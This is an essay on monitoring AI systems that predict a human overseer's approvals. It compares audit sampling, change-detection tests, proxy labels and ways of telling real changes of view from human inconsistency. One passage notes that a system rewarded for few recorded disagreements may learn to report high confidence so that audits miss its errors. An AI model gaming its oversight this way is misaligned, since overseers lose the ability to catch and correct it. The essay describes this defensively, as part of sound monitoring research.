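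They attribute this to retraining the model after every label, because the first update tended to make its predictions worse on these three datasets. When they froze the model, the new method overtook uniform sampling with predictions on all three. However, uniform sampling still used a model that was updated during that comparison, so the result does not isolate the effect of choosing cases.

Wu, Nair and colleagues' eighth dataset, the most worrying for anyone monitoring an overseer, contained 223 frauds among 142,404 card transactions. The initial model gave 39 of those frauds less than a 1% probability of being fraud. With 2.5% of transactions labeled, the targeted rule's intervals, which were meant to contain the true fraud rate 95% of the time, did so in only 64.6% of runs, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. The researchers suspect that the targeted rule rarely picked the frauds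 that the model had confidently missed. Runs without those frauds underestimated both the fraud rate and the uncertainty of that estimate.

Targeting reduced the number of audits needed in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026), which audits existing labels, including 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. The method groups records by label and camera station, estimates the error rate in each group, and audits more records from large groups with uncertain records. Estimating the Kenyan error rate to within two percentage points took a median of 603 audits, against 814 when the same method chose records uniformly. On three other datasets, the reduction ranged from 4% to 19%. A competing method that chose records in proportion to their predicted chance of error typically needed more than 5,000 audits on the Kenyan data. It also calculated its intervals differently, so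 the choice of records may not fully explain the difference.

For estimating an average, moderate targeting seems to save perhaps a fifth of the audits when cases differ widely and the error estimates are good. Otherwise, it seems to save none or even require extra audits.

### Why detecting a change is a different problem

All of these methods direct audits to cases where the overseer's old answers suggest the model is likely to be wrong. If the overseer's views change, the model can start making errors in cases it used to get right. Suppose an overseer has always let the assistant share their address with a delivery company, but after a data breach no longer wants it to. The model still predicts "yes" with high confidence, so a rule that targets likely errors will rarely send this case to the overseer.

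If the model predicts 1% disagreement on such requests and 10% on average, a rule that audits in proportion to predicted disagreement will audit them at a tenth of the average rate. If 2% of all decisions are audited, that is one such request in 500. The system would then make about 500 decisions on the topic, nearly all of them wrong, before getting a fresh answer from the overseer.

A single audit can also be most informative on topics where the model is confident. If a reversal would raise the disagreement rate on a topic from 1% to 90%, one disagreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by 90. A few audits are then enough to detect the reversal, provided that the system audits such topics at all.

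Monitoring the requests instead would miss such a change, as Cao's input trigger did. According to the survey *Active learning for data streams* (2023), only labels can reveal it. Some labeling rules therefore add randomness. *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) credits Žliobaitė and colleagues with a 2011 rule that multiplies the confidence threshold by a random number, so that it usually selects cases the model is unsure about but occasionally selects ones it is confident about.

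### Twenty topics and one reversal

Even uniform audits can miss a local change if the test pools all the answers. Suppose the operators sort decisions into 20 equally common topics, or strata, with 10% disagreement in each. If the overseer then reverses their view on one topic, disagreement there jumps to 90%, but the overall rate rises only to 14%.

| Test | Information per audit | Likelihood ratio needed | Audits needed |
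|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled test | 0.0080 | 1,000 | about 860 |
| A separate test for each stratum | 1.76 in the changed stratum | 20,000 | 5.6 in that stratum, or about 113 in all |

Under the first-order law, the pooled test needs log 1,000 / 0.0080 audits. The separate test on the changed stratum needs log 20,000 / 1.76 audits there, but the operators spread audits evenly, so only one audit in 20 falls in that stratum. At an audit rate of 2%, about 1,700 extra errors get through before the pooled test detects the change, compared with about 225 for the separate tests.

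The separate tests use a threshold 20 times as high because each is another chance of a false alarm. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, explain that the usual performance measures need adjusting when many detectors run at once. Multiplying by 20 is right if the operators want to limit the chance of any false alarm in a set of one-off tests. It is stricter than necessary if they only want an average of at least 1,000 audits between false alarms. Each audit adds only one gambler, in one stratum, so the earlier argument about total wealth applies to all 20 strata together. With a threshold of 1,000 in each stratum, the separate tests need about 79 audits.

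Separate tests are slow to detect a general change. If disagreement rises from 10% to 25% on every topic, the pooled test needs about 75 audits, while a stratum's own test needs about 107 in that stratum alone, although one of the 20 will often cross its threshold sooner by chance. The operators can run both kinds of test and double the thresholds to offset the added risk of a false alarm. The general change then takes about 82 audits to detect and the single reversal about 121, so neither takes many more than it would with the better test alone.

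The strata have to match the change reasonably well. If the overseer changes their mind about one delivery company and the stratum is "all sharing of addresses", cases involving other companies dilute the signal. Very fine strata avoid this, but each receives few audits. Operators can group cases in several overlapping ways, such as by topic, company and size of payment, and count each audit in every grouping, with thresholds adjusted for the total number of tests.

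Spreading audits evenly is also slower than following up suspicious answers. Suppose the system audits the topics in turn, moving on if the overseer agrees with the model but staying with a topic while its CUSUM score is above zero. With the higher threshold of 20,000, this finds the reversal after about 22 audits on average. Most unchanged topics take only one audit per visit, and the changed one needs about six. The guarantee against false alarms still holds because the system chooses each topic using only earlier answers.

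Engineers face the same choice when they can read only some of their sensors at a time. *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data* (2024) treats when to raise an alarm and which sources to sample next as linked decisions. *Approximately Optimal Multi-Stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) balances sampling the stream that looks most likely to have changed against exploring the others, and explores less over time. An operator whose overseer may change their mind again next year would want to set a minimum rate of exploration. Repeated questions on one topic can annoy an overseer, and the same mood may affect all the answers given in one sitting, so follow-up questions are best spread over several days.

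### Clues to where views have changed

Operators often have some idea which cases to check. The model's own uncertainty is already available and identifies cases that were always difficult, but for the reasons above it is a poor guide to new disagreements. A model trained on past audits to predict errors is usually better. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) build one from simple features such as the length of a medical note, which avoids relying on a predictor's confidence, since that may be miscalibrated. Such a model still learns only from errors that have already been found.

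Comparing a predictor trained on the overseer's whole history with one trained only on the past month can bring in newer information. A difference between their predictions suggests that the overseer's recent answers differ from older ones. The comparison doesn't help on topics without recent answers. Comparing two language models given the same old record is even less useful, since they may agree with each other and both be out of date.

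News of a data breach, a new job or a change in the law can suggest that the overseer's judgments have changed before any of their answers show it, which gives the operators a reason to audit the affected topics. The sampling rule in *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control* (2020) can take such news into account by starting each stream with a different score, based on how likely a change there seems.

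In the example of 20 topics, suppose the operators give the topic in the news a quarter of the audits and half of the gambler's stake. If the hint is right, detection takes about 17 audits instead of 113. If the overseer has changed their mind about one of the other topics, detection takes about 150. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the hint is plausible, though many changes of mind have private causes that don't appear in the news.

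High-stakes cases can be worth auditing even when disagreement is unlikely. If an error on case x does harm c(x), the total harm from errors is easiest to estimate when π is proportional to c × √p. At the same risk of disagreement, a payment decision that could do ten times the damage should then be ten times as likely to be audited. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in the Kenyan data, where mistaking cattle for a lion inflates a biodiversity score far more than confusing two common species. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, and the corrected labels gave 4.94. Across their datasets, estimating scores of this kind took 6% to 38% fewer audits when cases were chosen by the consequences of errors as well as by uncertainty, rather than by uncertainty alone.

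### A minimum chance for every case

Any of these clues can fail, so every case should have some chance of an audit. If cases of some kind have no chance of being audited, weighting the answers from other cases cannot make up for the missing ones. Very small probabilities are nearly as bad. The large-sample guarantee of Brawand and colleagues requires all probabilities to stay above a fixed minimum, and Lin and colleagues mix their targeted rule with a uniform one.

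Betting tests give another reason to avoid tiny sampling probabilities. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses predictions to reduce the noise in such a test, so one heavily weighted answer can move the estimate far in either direction. To keep the gambler's wealth from going negative, the bets must shrink as the smallest sampling probability does, so evidence builds up more slowly. In simulations with 500 questions, the paper's targeted betting test did much worse than the uniform version, even when given each question's true probability of a correct answer. That limit on bets doesn't apply to a one-sided test for a rise, like the weighted one above, but large weights still make its score erratic.

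Spreading half of the audits uniformly seems a sensible default. Each case's chance of being audited is then at least half the overall audit rate, and each disagreement gets at most twice the weight it would have under uniform auditing. In the example of 20 topics, detecting a reversal in the most neglected topic would take about 225 audits, compared with 113 under uniform auditing. If that topic received only a tenth of an even share, detection would take more than 1,100.

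The system under audit should not control the draw. If its confidence scores decide which cases the overseer sees, an overconfident model escapes scrutiny exactly where it is wrong. Training could make this worse without anyone intending it, since a system rewarded for causing few interruptions or few recorded disagreements may learn to report high confidence on the cases that an audit would expose. A safer procedure keeps the selection in a separate program:

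1. The system records the case and its prediction.
2. The separate program works out the audit probability from a fixed rule, which may use the system's confidence but always respects the minimum.
3. The program draws a random number that the system could not have known when it made the prediction.
4. If the draw selects the case, the overseer answers without seeing the prediction.
5. The program stores the probability along with the answer, so that the weights are correct later.

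The overseer can also distort the probabilities by skipping questions. If they ignored half of the financial audits in the table of 8,000 decisions, the weighted estimate would fall from 10% to about 7%, and a real rise could go unnoticed. The program should therefore log every unanswered audit and ask again, especially when most of the skipped questions are about one topic.

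## Can other data stand in for some of the fresh answers?

An overseer who answers 20 audits a week may leave thousands of decisions unaudited, but the system still has the case, its own prediction and a confidence score for each one. The operators can also use another AI model to predict what the overseer would say. A readily available source of estimated answers like this, called a proxy, can reduce the number of fresh answers a test needs but cannot replace them entirely.

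### Why unaudited cases cannot reveal a change of mind

Suppose the overseer's views change while the cases and the predictor stay the same, and a monitor has access to everything except fresh answers.

1. All of the monitor's data are either cases or things computed from cases, such as predictions, confidence scores and another model's estimates.
2. The change of mind affects only the answers that the overseer would give now, which the monitor never receives. Its data therefore have exactly the same distribution as if nothing had changed.
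3. The alarm depends only on those data, and perhaps on some random numbers. The probability of an alarm by any given date is therefore also the same as if nothing had changed.
4. If the monitor has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in its first year, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting the change in that year.

An operator could do as well by ignoring the data and drawing a random number. More data would not help, because the second step holds for any amount of data. Cao's input trigger failed for this reason when the error rate rose but the inputs stayed the same.

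Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a more general result. Even someone who knows exactly how answers used to depend on cases, and exactly which cases arrive now, cannot work out an arbitrary model's present accuracy without assumptions that determine how answers depend on cases today. A common assumption is that this dependence has not changed. For an overseer model, that means assuming the overseer has not changed their mind, which is what the operators want to check.

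Garg and colleagues also offer a practical way to estimate accuracy without new labels. Their method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the known error rate, then uses the share of new cases below it as the estimated new error rate. On many kinds of altered image and text data, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But if 10% of an overseer model's cases fall below the threshold before the overseer changes their mind, 10% will still fall below it afterwards, so the estimated error rate will stay the same.

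### What a monitor without labels can detect

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts the Podkopaev-Ramdas monitor to work without new labels. The more sensitive of the paper's two versions would work as follows for an overseer model.

1. Use old audits to train a second model that predicts, from the case alone, how likely the overseer is to disagree with the overseer model.
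2. Use other old audits to choose a score above which a case gets a flag. The threshold should catch as many disagreements as possible while keeping false flags to, say, a fifth of all flags.
3. After deployment, track the share of cases with flags and subtract the share of false flags found in the old audits. This estimates the share of cases that have a flag and on which the overseer would disagree.
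4. Raise an alarm if a lower confidence limit for this estimate exceeds an upper limit for its old value, plus any tolerance.

Suppose the second model flags 10% of cases, and the overseer disagrees with the prediction on 80% of those and about 2% of the rest. The overall disagreement rate is 10%, and the estimate in the third step is 8%. If difficult cases become more common and the flagged share rises to 29%, disagreement rises to about 25%. The estimate rises to 27%, and the monitor soon raises an alarm.

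If disagreement rises to 25% because the overseer has changed their mind, the flagged share stays at 10% and the estimate stays at 8%. The monitor also fails to detect a change in the predictor, because the second model was trained on the old predictor's errors and takes only the case as input. Amoukou and colleagues note that the predictor's own uncertainty could be used to flag cases instead. That score might respond to a new version of the predictor, but it would not respond to a change in the overseer.

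The false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags do not become a larger share of all cases. In the example they rise from 2% to about 6%, which makes the estimate slightly too high. The overestimate is harmless if disagreement has risen, but the alarm would be false if the overseer agreed with the prediction on all the additional flagged cases. The assumption held only about half the time in Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, although the excess was often less than one percentage point.

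They created thousands of shifts in four datasets by withholding certain kinds of cases from training and reintroducing them later. On average, the monitor caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the second model's predicted errors caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. In a harder test, income predictors trained on one US state's 2014 census data were applied to other states and years. The monitor caught 48% of the harmful shifts, with about 2% of alarms false. The monitor can therefore help detect when cases have become harder, but operators still need audits to detect when the overseer has changed their mind.

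### Correcting a proxy with a few real answers

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Guangyi Zhang and colleagues, combines a proxy's answers on many cases with real answers on a few. Let G be 1 if the proxy's answer differs from the overseer model's prediction, and 0 if they agree. G is thus a guess at D, the result that an audit would give. The estimated disagreement rate is

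average D in audited cases + η × (average G in unaudited cases − average G in audited cases)

where η is the weight given to the proxy. The part in brackets corrects for audits that happen to include unusually many or few of the cases that the proxy flags.

Suppose the operators audit 100 of 5,000 decisions and find 14 disagreements. The proxy flags 16% of the audited cases but 12% of the others, which suggests that the audits included more than their share of difficult cases. With a weight of 0.7 on this 4-point difference, the estimated disagreement rate falls from 14% to 14 − 0.7 × 4, or 11.2%.

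If the audited cases are a random sample, the two averages of G differ only by chance, so the correction averages zero and the estimate is right on average, however bad the proxy is. The weight must depend only on earlier data, because choosing it after seeing the current answers could bias the estimate.

The monitor averages these estimates from launch onward, calculates lower confidence limits for the average, and uses the Podkopaev-Ramdas rule to decide when to raise an alarm. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within the chosen limit, such as 5%, whatever the proxy's accuracy.

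Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model answering multiple-choice and similar questions, with other AI models as judges supplying proxy answers. At each step the monitor received one question with its correct answer and 15 without. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions that the small model could not answer, and the model's average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. A monitor that used only the correct answers raised an alarm at about step 530. In the main comparison, adding an AI judge brought the alarm forward to about step 500, though the improvement depended on the judge.

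| AI judge | Average alarm with a weight of 1 | Average alarm with a tuned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | step 528 | step 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | step 519 | step 498 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | step 492 | step 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | step 486 | step 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | step 461 | step 450 |

Counting from step 280, the best judge reduced the delay by roughly a third, from about 250 correct answers to 170. The weakest reduced it by less than a tenth.

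In another test, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and a larger network served as the proxy. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 with the proxy and about step 800 without it. A monitor that used no labels never raised one during the test. These experiments generally allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, so operators who want a stricter limit can expect longer delays.

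In both tests the cases became harder but the correct answers stayed the same, so a good judge could remain good throughout. The results are encouraging for detecting changes in the cases, but they don't show how well a proxy helps when the overseer's own answers change.

### How much a proxy can save

With n audits and plentiful unaudited cases, the variance of the corrected estimate is

(1/n) × (variance of D + η² × variance of G − 2η × covariance of D and G)

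The best weight is the covariance divided by the variance of G, which reduces the variance to

(variance of D / n) × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between D and G. As Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, explain, the number of labels needed therefore falls by a factor of about 1 − ρ². At a correlation of 0.7 the factor is 0.51. By the first-order law, detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 290 audits instead of 565, provided the correlation survives the change. When unaudited cases are limited, ρ² shrinks by the factor N/(n + N), where N is their number. At an audit rate of 2%, that factor is 0.98, so the loss is negligible.

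A correlation of 0.7 is hard to achieve when disagreement is rare. Chen and colleagues show how to calculate the correlation, ρ, for yes-or-no data from the share of disagreements the proxy catches and the share of agreements it wrongly flags. For a 10% disagreement rate, the calculation gives these results:

| Disagreements caught | Agreements wrongly flagged | Proxy's accuracy | ρ | Audits saved |
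|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% | none | 0% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 90% | 0.44 | 20% |
| 100% | 11.1% | 90% | 0.67 | 44% |
| 73% | 3% | 94.6% | 0.70 | 49% |

The first three proxies are equally accurate but save very different numbers of audits, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many audits a proxy will save. The last proxy must predict the overseer correctly 94.6% of the time to save about half the audits, while the overseer model is right only 90% of the time. Operators with a proxy that accurate would usually want to use it as the overseer model, unless it was too slow or expensive for live decisions.

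Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that an AI judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half the labels. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (2018) reports a far smaller saving for news summaries, where combining human ratings with an automatic score helped only as much as having 6% more ratings.

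Tuning the weight also uses some of the information in the audits. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that for normally distributed data, a proxy makes the estimate worse unless its correlation with the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of audits. With 20 audits, the threshold is about 0.24. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, the proxy's correlation was 0.81, but when the same labels were used both to set the weight and to estimate the average, the intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Zhang and colleagues avoid this reuse by setting the weight from the previous 60 steps.

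Another drawback is that their confidence limits must allow for a wider range of values. An audit result lies between 0 and 1, but a corrected estimate can fall anywhere from −η to 1 + η. Suppose the permitted rate is 15%, the rate has been 25% since launch, and the proxy has a correlation of 0.7. By Zhang and colleagues' approximate formula, with a 5% false-alarm allowance, the proxy reduces the number of audits needed only from about 151 to 144. If the rate has instead been 16%, the proxy reduces the number from about 8,500 to 5,000. With these limits, proxies help most with small rises above the permitted rate, which also take the most audits to detect.

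### When the proxy is out of date too

Using the overseer model as a proxy for its own overseer doesn't improve the estimate, even though its predictions are already available. The proxy's answer always equals the model's prediction, so G and the correction are always 0, and the estimate is just the average from the audits.

The model's confidence can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no error with a squared error based on confidence, and their image monitor raised an alarm at step 760 instead of 790 without a separate proxy. In the earlier example with 5% disagreement on routine requests and 45% on financial ones, setting G to the rate for each type of request would save about 19% of the audits.

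A separate AI model trained on the overseer's old answers can work well until the overseer changes their mind. The last proxy in the table catches 73% of disagreements. If disagreement rises to 25%, and the new disagreements are spread evenly over cases where the overseer used to agree with the model, the proxy flags only 3% of the new disagreements. The correlation falls from 0.70 to 0.40 and the saving from 49% to 16%. The remaining saving comes from predicting the old disagreements. The proxy still flags 10% of all cases.

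A complete reversal on one topic is worse, because the proxy then flags exactly the wrong cases. The correlation on that topic becomes −0.7, and a weight still set at 0.7 gives the estimate about two and a half times the variance it would have without a proxy. But disagreement on the topic would jump from 10% to 90%, so a few audits there would reveal the change.

The corrected estimate remains right on average in both examples because the correction uses fresh answers. Methods that measure a proxy's error rates only once lack this protection. For example, *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates an AI judge's error rates on a small labeled sample, then uses them to adjust the judge's verdicts on a large unlabeled set. If an operator applied old error rates to the proxy above, the adjusted disagreement rate would stay at 10% after the change of mind.

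Researchers who use language models in place of human participants face a similar problem. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) recommend treating people's answers as the standard and the models' answers as potentially informative data. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) warns that matching people on some tasks is not enough evidence that a model will match them on related ones. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* adds that the conditions for replacing people with a model become less plausible the more a new experiment differs from past ones, although a replacement would be most valuable for those experiments.

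Signals that depend on the overseer's current views make more durable proxies. Suppose the overseer later undoes 30% of the actions they would have rejected and 1% of those they would have approved. If G records whether the overseer undid the action, it saves about 20% of the audits when disagreement is 10%, and about 21% when it is 25%. Between those two levels of disagreement, the share of actions undone rises from 3.9% to 8.3%, which could prompt extra audits. Undoing an action is itself a kind of fresh answer, so this is consistent with the impossibility argument. But an overseer who gets busy may stop noticing bad actions, and the falling undo rate would then make a stale model look current unless audits continued to correct for it.

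## How is a change of view told from ordinary inconsistency?

People often contradict themselves without having changed their minds, so an overseer who disagrees with a prediction now might have agreed with it an hour later. An operator can therefore mistake inconsistency for a change of view, or miss a real change by treating every disagreement as inconsistency.

### How often people contradict themselves

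Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, participants made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of their features, which made the repeats harder to recognize.

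On three easy cases, where almost everyone favored the same patient, participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial cases, 12% to 14% of answers went against the participant's usual choice. The range was 5% to 10% in the smaller study, and the paper's abstract gives an overall range of about 10% to 18%. Some participants split their answers evenly on a controversial case, and only five of the 52 in the larger study's analysis gave the same answer every time on all six cases.

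Careless clicking does not seem to explain the inconsistency. Participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back in under 2% of trials. Their unusual answers also took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds on one case, against 9.1 for their usual answers. The best predictor of inconsistency was how nearly equal the two patients were under the participant's priorities, which the researchers estimated from all of that person's choices. The number of differences between the patients mattered little, since the patients in one of the easy cases differed on all five features.

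*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up with 404 people, found that 6% to 20% of answers went against the person's usual choice. People were again more inconsistent on harder cases.

Judgments about AI responses can be even less consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions, then judge the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Some of the changes may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response, and ten people is a small sample.

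Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for repeated exchanges in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in which the same person had rated both, and the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers also examined 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges and judged that in 25 of them the content gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 14, they thought the person had weighed real but competing considerations differently each time.

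Some judgments are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some of them again after a long delay with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Consistency therefore varies by task, so an operator can't use a figure from a different task, and few such figures exist. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported asking the same annotator twice.

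### A floor under the disagreement rate

Let m be how often, as a fraction, an overseer gives their less common answer to a case. The best possible model of the overseer predicts the more common answer, so it is wrong with probability m. Training cannot reduce the model's average error rate below the average of m over all cases.

Two answers to the same case differ with probability

2 × m × (1 − m)

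because either of them can be the unusual one. An m of 14% gives a 24% chance of contradiction. Working backwards from the 32% of comparisons that changed after three days, m would be 20% if all the comparisons were equally difficult. If some were coin tosses and the rest were perfectly stable, the average m would be 32%. No predictor could reach a 10% baseline with such answers.

Keswani and colleagues saw the effect in models trained on individual participants. For one kind of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. The least stable group's errors also tended to increase with the number of questions since training, so some of the instability may have been real drift.

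The baseline should include the floor, and it will if the operators measure it as the audits do, by comparing predictions with single fresh answers. Removing some of the inconsistency from the baseline makes later audits misleading. Suppose the acceptance check asks each question three times and scores the model against the majority answer. With m at 14%, a perfect model disagrees with the majority only 5% of the time, but with 14% of single answers in later audits. The disagreement rate would appear to nearly triple on the first day.

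Since m depends on the type of case, the floor depends on the mix of cases. If one case in ten is a close call with an m of 14% and the rest have an m of 1%, the floor is 2.3%. If half are close calls, it is 7.5%. Separate baselines for close calls and easier cases stop a shift in the mix from looking like a change of mind.

Inconsistency also makes real changes harder to detect. If the overseer completely reverses their view on a topic where m is 1%, disagreement with a previously perfect model rises from 1% to 99%, and each audit yields about 4.5 units of log evidence. Where m is 14%, disagreement rises from 14% to 86%, and each audit yields about 1.3 units.

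### Asking old questions again

One way to look for a change of view is to train a new model on recent answers and compare it with the old one, but models trained on small samples differ even when the person's views have not changed. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and found that two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible choices. When they simulated a person who followed one fixed rule perfectly, the models agreed on only about 89%.

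Asking the overseer an old question again avoids this problem. A question kept for this purpose, with its stored answer, is called an anchor question. Suppose the operators choose 60 old permission requests at random, ask the overseer about them again, and get these results.

| | Approves now | Refuses now |
|---|---|---|
| Approved before | 30 | 10 |
| Refused before | 2 | 18 |

The overseer has changed 12 answers, or 20% of the total. Ordinary inconsistency could produce that many changes. Their direction is stronger evidence of a change of view, since ten of the 12 went from approval to refusal.

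If the overseer's views have not changed, a switch from approving a request to refusing it is as likely as a switch from refusing to approving. If the overseer approves a request with probability p each time it comes up, the chance of approving and then refusing it is p × (1 − p), and the chance of refusing and then approving it is (1 − p) × p. These are equal for any p, so the result holds even if p differs for every request and the overseer leans heavily towards approval.

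The number of flips in one direction therefore behaves like the number of heads in tosses of a fair coin. This is McNemar's test, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that only the pairs with different answers matter. The chance of a split at least as uneven as ten to two, in either direction, is

2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 4%

where 66, 12 and 1 are the numbers of ways to get 10, 11 and 12 heads in 12 tosses.

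This test needs no baseline for the overseer's inconsistency, because an erratic overseer produces more flips but still about as many in one direction as in the other. The test can miss a real change for the same reason. An overseer who has become stricter about payments and more relaxed about calendars may flip equally often in both directions. Testing each topic separately would reveal this, though running several tests requires a stricter threshold for each. The total number of flips would also rise, but the operators can recognize a rise only if they know how often this overseer normally flips.

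A useful set of old questions includes both clear-cut requests and close calls. On a request with an m of 1%, an overseer whose view hasn't changed has only a 2% chance of flipping, so a single flip is strong evidence of a reversal. But an overseer who becomes slightly stricter will change their answers to close calls first.

### Checking after every flip

The 4% figure applies to a fixed set of questions, checked once. An operator who asks a few old questions a week can use the betting test from earlier, with bets on the direction of each flip. Let F be +1 when an approval becomes a refusal and −1 for the reverse. Then

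new W = old W × (1 + λ × F)

with λ between −1 and 1. Unchanged answers leave the wealth alone. If flips are equally likely in both directions, the game is fair, so an alarm at 20 keeps its 5% guarantee.

The operators may not know which way the overseer will move, so they can spread the stake evenly over every λ from −1 to 1. After a flips in one direction and b in the other, total wealth is

2ᵃ⁺ᵇ × a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

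where a! means a × (a − 1) × … × 1. For ten flips against two, this comes to only 4.8, although the fixed test put the probability below 5%. Sixteen against three gives 27, which is enough for an alarm. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a test of this kind to compare two language models on the same questions, and reports that allowing for checks at any time roughly doubles the threshold for declaring a difference.

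Each stored answer should count only once. If the overseer's original refusal was a fluke, they will probably approve the request every time they see it again. Repeating the request five times would then produce five flips in the same direction, all caused by one odd answer.

### Memory and the choice of old questions

An overseer who remembers the earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which hides a change of view. Memory can also make an unchanged overseer switch answers more often in one direction than the other. For example, if they remember and repeat half of their old refusals but none of their old approvals, they will turn approvals into refusals twice as often as the reverse.

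When a question is asked again, a long gap helps, as does mixing old questions with new ones and shuffling the details. Rewording the question is riskier. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that people rated equivalent requests with different wording more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor as 100 for harm and an equivalent one as 0. If the new wording sounds more alarming than the old, the overseer will seem to have become stricter. Operators can plan ahead by writing two versions of each question and choosing at random which to ask first, so that any effect of wording pushes flips equally in both directions.

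A biased choice of old answers to recheck can make it look as if an overseer's view has changed when it hasn't. Suppose an overseer approves each of a group of borderline requests with probability 70%, both then and now. Among 100 old answers chosen at random, about 70 are approvals and 30 are refusals. On rechecking, about 21 approvals become refusals and about 21 refusals become approvals. But if the operators worry most about past approvals and choose 90 approvals and ten refusals, they will see about 27 flips to refusal and seven to approval. By the coin-toss calculation, a split that uneven has less than a 0.1% chance.

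Exam boards face this problem when they rescore old papers to find out whether their markers have become stricter. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, give an example in which the same rescoring behavior looks like no change, greater leniency or greater strictness, depending only on how many papers of each original score the board selects. They solve this by taking papers with the same first score and comparing two second scores, one given in the original period and one given now. In their simulations, this comparison detected drift effectively and the usual one did not. For an overseer, the same method would check whether old approvals turn into refusals more often now than they did when the overseer saw the same kind of request again within a week. This requires some repeated questions from the period when the model was known to be current.

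Selecting the most contested cases has a similar effect. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators re-rated texts on which the original annotators had disagreed to different degrees. Their ratings changed more where the original disagreement was larger, and the two then agreed with each other far more than before. Some of this would happen without any new insight, because the texts with the largest disagreements tend to have the oddest answers, and the next answer is usually less odd. Ratings changed somewhat even for texts with almost no original disagreement.

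### Fatigue and practice

Flips can go mostly in one direction because the overseer was fresh on one occasion and tired on the other. In the Anthropic experiment described at the start, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was measuring this. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and any one person may change by more or less than the figures differ.

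If one overseer's answers moved in the same way, about four refusals would become approvals for every approval that became a refusal in a retest late in a session. The operators might conclude that the overseer had become more lenient, even though only the time of asking had changed. Fatigue can also hide a stale model. If the overseer has become stricter but approves everything after the fiftieth prompt, the answers in late audits will match the predictions of a model that still predicts approval.

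Operators can record how many questions came before each audit and compare old and new answers only when they come from similar points in a session. Better still, they can put audits near the start, before the overseer tires, and limit their number.

Repeating a few questions within one sitting seems an obvious way to check whether the overseer is paying attention. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose this for paid annotators, using the formula

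probability of the same answer twice = 1/2 + η × (1 − δ) / 2

Here η is the probability that the annotator treats a question carefully, and δ/2 is the chance that even a careful annotator contradicts their first answer. A careless annotator is assumed to answer by coin toss. With δ at 0.2, a fall in η from 95% to 80% lowers agreement from 88% to 82%. A fixed-size test with 5% error rates would need about 380 repeated questions to distinguish those two levels of agreement, which is too many for one overseer. Agreement also depends only on the product of η and 1 − δ, so repeats alone cannot distinguish carelessness from honest indecision. Repeats would also miss a tired overseer who approves everything, because those answers are consistent.

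People's answers can also change because practice has improved their judgment. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people each labeled 30 dialogues for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery. They labeled about 174 others over two weeks, then relabeled the original 30. On average, they kept only about 65% of their original labels, although the total number of labels only fell from 1,821 to 1,816.

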